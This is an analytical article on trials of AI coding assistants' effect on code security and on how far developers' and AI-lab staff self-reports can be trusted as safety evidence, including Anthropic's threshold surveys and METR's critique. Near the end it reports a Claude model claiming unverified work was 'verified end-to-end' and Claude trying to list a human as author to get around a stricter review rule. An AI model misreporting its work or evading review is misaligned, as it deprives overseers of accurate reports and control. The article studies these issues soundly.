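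Yardim and colleagues emphasize a comparison more favorable to AI. Among participants asked both to use AI and to store passwords securely, those who used AI wrote significantly more secure code than those who didn't. But participants decided for themselves whether to use it. Six of the seven who ignored the request to use AI had also, at first, ignored the one about passwords. They may have been less careful, which would explain their low scores even if AI gave no benefit.

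Six people declined to revise their plain-text solutions, and most of them said the passwords were already encrypted, encoded or otherwise secure. Several had used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters that anyone can convert back without a key. The password `hunter2` becomes `aHVudGVyMg==`, which looks encrypted to someone who doesn't recognize Base64.

The researchers also watched 21 students do a similar task. One asked ChatGPT how to protect a password and received code that used bcrypt, a secure method. When the student couldn't install the required library, they asked for a way to hash passwords without adding one. ChatGPT suggested a simple hash with no salt, which is less secure, and the student used it.

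Explicit warnings do not always work either. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelancers did a password storage task. In three of the four conditions, they had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had altered to suggest MD5, an outdated hash function that is unsafe for passwords. Security prompts, warnings about the AI's suggestions and official guidelines all made developers more aware of security. But 32% of those told that the AI's recommendations were insecure still accepted weak suggestions, mistakenly believing they were secure and often feeling confident about it. Because the assistant was altered, like the one in Oh and colleagues' study, the results don't measure how often ordinary assistants give bad advice.

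### Agents

No randomized trial seems to have compared the security of code that people write with and without an agent. The closest evidence is a small uncontrolled study of people using an agent and a large experiment on agents working alone.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, an agent from Google. The engineers chose whether to add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. None mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it. Only two noticed security problems that the task description didn't point out.

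One engineer, who had about a year and a half of experience, asked the agent for a function that lets users update their profiles. The agent's code took the user's ID from the request itself, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The engineer saw this immediately. The other engineer finished a bug fix and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent brought up a type of attack the engineer hadn't considered.

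The paper concludes that AI moves developers' attention to security from writing code to reviewing it. Several engineers described this change in interviews, and one said that with AI, "security considerations take a backseat in my head". But the researchers observed each person only once, using AI, so the engineers might have overlooked the same problems when writing the code themselves. Some may also have taken less care because nobody would use the result. One was satisfied with his code for the study but said it wouldn't have satisfied him at work.

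Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested coding agents without human developers. He wrote 100 descriptions of web applications and gave each one to two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent built every application twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. These included protection against request forgery, which nearly everyone in the Gemini experiment had left out.

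Security scanners reported 35% fewer problems per application when the prompt included this paragraph (confidence interval 29% to 40%). The effect was about the same for both agents. But the agents used roughly twice as many outside packages, partly because they added logins and similar features to applications that had no users. As a result, the applications contained more packages with known serious vulnerabilities, even though serious problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half.

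The scanners' results are a rough measure, because nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit the problems they reported. The experiment shows that a standard paragraph can make agents' code more secure in some ways. It had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether developers would have written better or worse code without the agents.

Egli and Balebako tried out their method by giving 13 programming exercises to five OpenAI models, 60 times each. The models' code gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. For human code, the researchers took published solutions, including some by top-ranked programmers in an online contest, and all of these worked. Comparing them with everything the models wrote would have been unfair, because only the human code had been selected from successful work.

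They also found too few security flaws to draw a conclusion. The flaws seemed to depend more on the exercise than on the model, and the human solutions appeared to contain similar ones. If that pattern holds more widely, the choice of tasks could affect an experiment's result as much as the choice of assistant.

### How the new results compare with 2022

Although most of these papers appeared in 2026, many of the assistants they tested were already old by then:

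| Study | Assistant or model |
|---|---|
| Yardim and colleagues | Participants' choice, mostly ChatGPT, in early 2024 |
| Naiakshina and colleagues | An altered assistant similar to ChatGPT |
| Jost and colleagues | Free and paid Gemini, versions not stated |
| Mousavi and colleagues | Copilot with GPT-4o |
| *From Preventive to Reactive* | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Egli and Balebako | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, without developers |
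| Andročec | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, without developers |

GPT-4o, from 2024, is several generations behind the models that developers use in late 2026. The models in Andročec's study are much closer to current ones, but they also have successors. None of the experiments with a control group without AI tested a model from the past year.

People don't notice when their code is insecure, and this part of the Stanford finding has held up best. The same was true of the professionals Mousavi and colleagues studied, freelancers who mistook Base64 for encryption, and developers who accepted weak suggestions despite a warning. Later studies have not clearly replicated the finding that AI makes people more confident. In the Copilot experiment, as many people called their code secure without AI as with it.

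No one has clearly repeated the finding that ordinary AI assistants make people's code less secure. In the Stanford experiment, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI as without it. In the Gemini experiment, the odds of avoiding a flaw were 1.3 times as high with the free version and 1.5 times as high with the paid one. The lower ends of the confidence intervals were 0.88 and 1.06, before correction for multiple comparisons. The two outcomes aren't identical, and the exclusions could have biased the Gemini result, but that experiment would probably have detected harm as large as the Stanford estimate.

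Better models may explain the difference. When asked for encryption, the Codex model that the Stanford participants used suggested a cipher that was easy to break. In Yardim and colleagues' study, ChatGPT recommended bcrypt to a student who had asked about password validation and had not been told to make the code secure, though the student did not use it. But that is a single case, and the tasks and participants changed along with the models. None of these newer experiments with developers repeated the Stanford encryption task, which supplied most of the evidence of harm.

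## What the trials imply for self-reports as safety evidence

AI companies use self-reports much like the ones in these trials when they decide how dangerous a new model is. Staff estimate how much the model speeds up their work, and the company treats their answers as evidence about whether AI is starting to accelerate AI research. Developers also vouch for code that safety work depends on. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, reports that staff used the model under time pressure to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic warns that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

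### Staff surveys in system cards

Anthropic's safety policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model would cross one of them, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to describe the main risks from a model that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and explain how it had reduced them. The worry is that automated research could speed up AI progress so much that current ways of assessing risk would stop working.

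Anthropic used to rule this out with automated tests. By late 2025 its models had passed most of them, so it also asked its staff:

| Model | People surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Productivity with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users of Claude Code | 0 said yes | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 2 said yes and 3 said likely within three months, but 0 after follow-up | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
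| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18, plus a separate productivity poll of 130 | 1 said yes and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | Geometric mean about 4× |

(For the first two models, the company reported percentage increases. An increase of 100% is 2×.)

Anthropic decided in advance to treat the survey as evidence that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and their median productivity estimate was below 3×. Participants first spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work.

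The Opus 4.6 survey had no such rule but carried more weight. Anthropic writes that its decision about the threshold rested "primarily" on the survey. The decision mattered less in practice than it sounds, because the company had already promised to write the risk report that crossing the threshold would require.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the survey only as supporting evidence and relied mainly on the judgment of the executive responsible for the policy, who had talked to staff and watched how they worked. In June 2026, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic combined staff estimates of productivity with measures of AI usage and output.

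Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 cites no staff survey on this question. It includes a test called CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

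Yet the most important factor was still the impression of staff, who had used Mythos 5.1 extensively, that it was not close to replacing them. When the model scored slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5 on CoBench, Anthropic suggested that the result might be an artifact of the test, partly because staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful. That may be right, but such impressions are also self-reports, and without a survey nobody outside the company can tell how many people shared them.

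### What 16 answers can show

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds that the Opus 4.6 survey provides little evidence about the level of risk.

The most reassuring answer to the main question was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50% within three months. Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so even well-judged answers could not show that the chance was very low.

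METR also criticizes Anthropic's follow-up, in which Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Anthropic reported that they had either misread the threshold or changed their minds, but METR later learned that one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic had good reason to contact them, since several had given other answers that didn't fit. But contacting only this group could correct answers that overstated the risk, not ones that understated it.

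Suppose that, of 16 people, 4 think the model could replace a researcher and 12 don't. A quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer, so 6 people say yes, 3 of them by mistake. If the company contacts only those 6, the 3 mistaken ones change their answer and the count drops to 3. That is closer to the true number, 4, than the original count was, but it still misses the person who said no by mistake. If follow-up works as intended, contacting only the people who said yes can leave the final count too low but never too high.

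The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its title included the safety level at stake, and the key table was about abilities that "we don't expect to see" soon. METR considers the 50% option a significant problem, and the wording, the follow-up and the small sample minor ones. Zero yes answers from 16 randomly chosen people would be compatible with up to about 20% of all staff saying yes.

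Even an honest and accurate self-report could fail to reveal the danger. METR points out that AI might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the research direction. A report that AI had not fully replaced any researcher would then be true, even though AI progress could be speeding up enormously.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for different reasons. METR had found limits to the model's abilities in its own tests, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

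Other critics worried that the survey's respondents were the company's own employees. The AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey.

### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran a larger and more detailed survey between February and April 2026. Of the 349 respondents, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more *value* they produced, meaning work that they, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

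Speed and value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the person can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth only two hours of ordinary work to the team, the week produced 38 hours' worth of value instead of 40, a loss of 5%.

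METR expects reports of speed to overstate what matters for AI progress. But value is harder to estimate than speed, and two of the questions about value that should have produced nearly equivalent answers didn't.

People who used AI more reported larger gains, and METR's own employees reported the smallest of any group. They may have known about the 2025 perception gap and lowered their estimates toward the truth, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also help less with the work they do. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation, but the survey results are consistent with all three.

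Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI or unusual experience with it. METR also recruited through its own contacts, who responded much more often, and it paid about 70% of the participants.

The answers were often careless. About two-thirds of respondents triggered at least one of METR's checks for suspicious answers, most often by giving shares of their working time that added up to at least 150%. METR removed only the 10 worst responses.

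METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the resulting work in two cases, and is confident that both people overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two other claims because they didn't match what it knew about agents. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

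Respondents also estimated the gain for a year earlier, March 2025, and the median was 1.3 times. That is close to the 1.25 times speedup that developers in the METR trial believed they had at the time, even though the trial measured a slowdown. A figure can therefore agree well with earlier self-reports and still be far from the measurement. The match doesn't show that the 1.3 is wrong, because these are different people answering a different question.

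### Why a larger survey doesn't remove bias

A simple model separates two kinds of error:

report = truth + bias + noise

Noise differs from person to person and averages out. Bias pushes everyone's answer in the same direction, so it stays in the average. If *n* people respond and their individual noise has a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected squared error of the average is

bias² + *σ*² ÷ *n*

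Suppose AI saves people 10% of their time, they overestimate this by 25 percentage points on average, and individual estimates vary around that average with a standard deviation of 60 points. The typical error of the average estimate is then √(625 + 225), or about 29 points, with 16 respondents, and still about 25 points with 1,600.

The larger survey can be even more misleading. Its average will be close to 35%, with a confidence interval from about 32% to 38%, which excludes the true value of 10%. The small survey's interval around the same average runs from about 6% to 64%, wide enough to include the true value.

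Comparing groups helps only if they share the same bias:

difference in reports = true difference + (bias with AI − bias without AI)

Suppose code security is scored from 0 to 100. Code written without AI deserves 50 but its developers give it 70, while code written with AI deserves 40 but its developers give it 75. Judged by self-reports, the AI group's code appears 5 points better when it is actually 10 points worse, because AI raised the developers' overestimate from 20 points to 35. The two groups' self-reports are therefore not comparable, even though random assignment makes the developers themselves comparable. The Stanford experiment found this pattern in its averages, though later experiments have not clearly reproduced it.

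Agents can change the bias in developers' self-reports in a new way, because they also report on their own work. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5 and found 16 in which the model described work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one, Claude described a change to a revenue report as "verified end-to-end" after running only preliminary checks, and the change failed as soon as the user ran it. A developer who believes such a message will repeat the mistake in their own report, a source of error that developers working without AI don't have.

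The same problem affects comparisons over time. The median reported productivity multiplier was 2 for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the first survey mostly asked heavy users and the second deliberately included others, so the equal medians don't show that the newer model was no more useful. The later poll about Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4, but it asked different people and used a different kind of average. Some of the increase is probably real, but these surveys can't show how much.

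### Why one can't subtract the 2025 gap

Developers in the METR trial overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. Subtracting 40 points from other self-reports may not be a reliable correction. It would reduce a claim of being twice as fast, which means needing 50% less time, to a time saving of 10%.

This correction produces absurd results. The largest time saving anyone could report, 100%, would become 60%, which would mean that nobody could be more than 2.5 times as fast with AI.

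One could also correct by multiplication. The developers thought their tasks took 80% as long with AI, and the trial measured 119%, so the true time was about 1.49 times what they believed. Both methods turn the developers' belief into the measured slowdown, apart from rounding, but they disagree about larger claims:

| Report | Time saved, as reported | After subtracting 40 points | After multiplying the time by 1.49 |
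|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 50% | 10% (1.1 times as fast) | 26% (1.3 times) |
| 3 times as fast | 67% | 27% (1.4 times) | 50% (2 times) |
| 4 times as fast | 75% | 35% (1.5 times) | 63% (2.7 times) |
| 10 times as fast | 90% | 50% (2 times) | 85% (6.7 times) |

One method gives a moderate speedup when applied to the median in METR's survey, and the other gives a doubling. The trial doesn't show which is right, because it covered only one combination of belief and measurement.

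The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the gap between belief and measurement could be about 22 to 59 points, even ignoring the uncertainty in what developers believed. If someone reports being twice as fast, which is a 50% time saving, subtracting that gap gives anything from a 28% saving to a 9% slowdown.

The correction comes from 16 developers who used early 2025 tools on projects they knew well. In the 2022 Copilot trial, freelancers estimated less than the measured gain, so a correction based on them would raise self-reported gains instead of lowering them. There is no good reason to expect the 2025 gap between estimated and measured speed to apply to researchers at Anthropic using agents in 2026.

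METR notes that public surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments. But most of the experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys came later, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

### How often developers catch their own insecure code

For security, one can ask how often a self-report would have raised the alarm. On the first task in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, all 44 solutions were insecure by the researchers' standard, and 4 developers said so:

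4 ÷ 44 ≈ 9%

A company that relied on these developers to flag insecure code would have caught 9% of it (4 of 44), with a confidence interval of about 4% to 21%. Counting neutral answers as warnings would raise the figure to 30% (13 of 44).

The researchers' standard was strict, and some of these developers may have thought their code was secure enough for a small exercise. But they knew the researchers would judge its security, so indifference alone probably doesn't explain the low figure.

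Catching few flaws doesn't by itself make the assurance worthless. What matters is whether developers say "secure" more often when it is true. The experiment can't show this, since nobody wrote a secure solution, but it is possible to work out what would follow from a generous assumption. On this task, 31 of 44 developers with insecure code, or 70%, called it secure. Suppose developers with secure code would do so 90% of the time, and that half of all code is secure. After a developer's assurance, the chance that the code is secure is

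0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

The assurance has raised it by only 6 points. An assurance from developers who know the relevant flaws would be stronger evidence, but a company would have to identify those developers without relying on their confidence.

### The same optimism, opposite errors

Optimism about AI can lead staff to overstate how much it speeds up research, which exaggerates a warning sign and may cause the company to take precautions too early. But the same optimism can lead developers to overstate how secure their code is, which hides a danger.

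Some reassuring conclusions from staff surveys are stronger than they look because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If their median estimate of the gain is still below 3 times, the true gain is probably below 3 too. This argument works only if the answers really are too high. They could instead be too low if the survey hints at the expected answer or employees would rather not delay a release.

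The figure of 4 times for Mythos Preview shows how much depends on later steps in the argument. Anthropic estimates that this gain in productivity makes its overall progress less than twice as fast, partly because research also needs computing power. It adds that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Suppose the two are connected by a power law:

speed of progress = productivity^*e*

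The conclusion depends more on the value of *e* than on the error in the survey. If a 40-fold gain doubles the pace of progress, *e* is about 0.19, and a 4-fold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If staff exaggerated and the true gain was 2-fold, progress would be 1.14 times as fast. But if *e* were 0.5, a 4-fold gain would double the pace.

People outside the company read the figure differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says the figure, if true, would mean much faster AI progress than the piece's author expects, and discusses what Anthropic means by it. On one reading, Anthropic with AI does as well as it would without AI if all its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. Staff who answered a quick poll may have had something much weaker in mind, such as finishing particular tasks four times as fast.

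Companies could learn to discount all self-reported speedups. This would be dangerous because staff would probably be among the first to notice if AI did start to accelerate research dramatically. A company that routinely subtracted 40 percentage points from reported time savings would read a 10-fold speedup (90% less time) as a 2-fold one (50% less time).

### What self-reports are good for

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. If METR paid 70% of its 349 survey respondents an average of $200 each, it spent about $49,000, or $140 per respondent. Wages in its second trial came to about $1,400 per developer. A poll inside a company costs almost nothing and can be finished between training a model and releasing it, while a trial takes months. Companies can also survey staff about secret projects that outside researchers will never see.

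People are better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating the size of the effect. In the METR trial, the slowdown disappeared on the tasks where developers had expected AI to help most, although they overestimated the benefit there too. A company can therefore use self-reports to decide which tasks to examine, but not to measure how much AI helps.

Specific descriptions are even more useful. Staff who tested Opus 4.6 told Anthropic that it struggled to manage week-long tasks by itself and to revise its plans when it received new information. Someone else can check these claims by giving the model a week-long task, but can't check a bare estimate of "2 times" that way.

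Self-reports are sometimes the best evidence available. As developers become unwilling to work without AI, researchers lose the control group they would normally use to measure a speedup. Outside evaluators depend on self-reports too. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends. According to METR's summary in Anthropic's card, the information included the company's benchmark scores, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its employees.

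### Making them stronger

The best improvement is to measure the effect for some of the people who answer the survey. A company could ask everyone for an estimate, run a trial with a random subset, and use the gap in that subset to correct the overall average:

corrected estimate = average report of everyone − (average report of subset − measured average of subset)

Suppose 300 employees report needing 60% less time on average. In a random subset of 30, the average report is 58% and the measured saving is 15%, a gap of 43 points. Subtracting that gap from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 17%. Unlike the 2025 gap, this one comes from the same workplace, tools and period. But if the gap varies between people with a standard deviation of 40 points, a subset of 30 leaves the estimate uncertain by about 14 points either way, however many others fill in the survey. The method also fails if the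 employees who value AI most refuse to join the subset.

Checking individual claims is easier, but the choice of claims matters. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different. METR checked the seven highest answers in its survey and also found exaggeration. Both checked only striking claims, which are more likely than others to be too high. Checking a random sample would show whether ordinary answers are also exaggerated, and whether some people underestimate what AI does for them.

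Better wording would fix some of the problems with the Opus 4.6 survey. METR recommends a neutral title and either an option for a chance below 1% or space to enter any percentage. For productivity, it prefers questions about value to questions about speed. Security questions could also be more specific. It is harder to answer "Does your code check that the name in the certificate matches the server?" with misplaced confidence than "Is your code secure?" The specific question also tells developers who have never heard of the check that it exists. None of the trials tested whether such questions work better.

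METR also suggests asking managers or researchers who study productivity, because they might give more grounded answers about the value people produce. Managers see a team's finished work rather than one person's effort. The idea is plausible but lacks direct evidence, as nobody seems to have compared managers' estimates with a measured effect. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, since the economists and machine-learning experts who predicted the result of the 2025 trial were further off than the developers.

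Asking the same people the same questions again would make trends easier to interpret, provided that the bias stays about the same. METR hopes to resurvey its respondents, who expect that by March 2027 they will produce 2.5 times as much value with AI as they would without it. If they then report 1.5 times, their forecast was wrong by their own account, but if they report 2.5 times, they may have been right or may have kept the same mistaken belief.

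For security, the obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer review the code. Mousavi and colleagues had two people independently check every solution, and they agreed almost perfectly (Cohen's kappa of 0.97). They checked by hand because a well-regarded scanning tool had missed the relevant flaws in early tests. Both reviewers worked from the same list of flaws, so they could still have missed others, but neither had written the code or had any stake in it.

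A company can also begin by reviewing a random sample of the code that developers called secure. If reviewers find serious flaws in 8 of 20 pieces, probably between about 22% and 61% of such code has serious flaws. This estimate is rough, but it comes from inspecting the code rather than asking developers about it.

Review rules should not depend on self-reports either. In one case Anthropic describes, changes at the company needed approval from two people if an agent wrote them, but only one if a human did. Claude had earlier saved a note telling itself to list the human user as the author, and it tried to do so again, but a permission check blocked the attempt.

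A company can also reduce how much depends on self-reports. Anthropic did this by committing to write a risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not anyone could show that the model had crossed the threshold.
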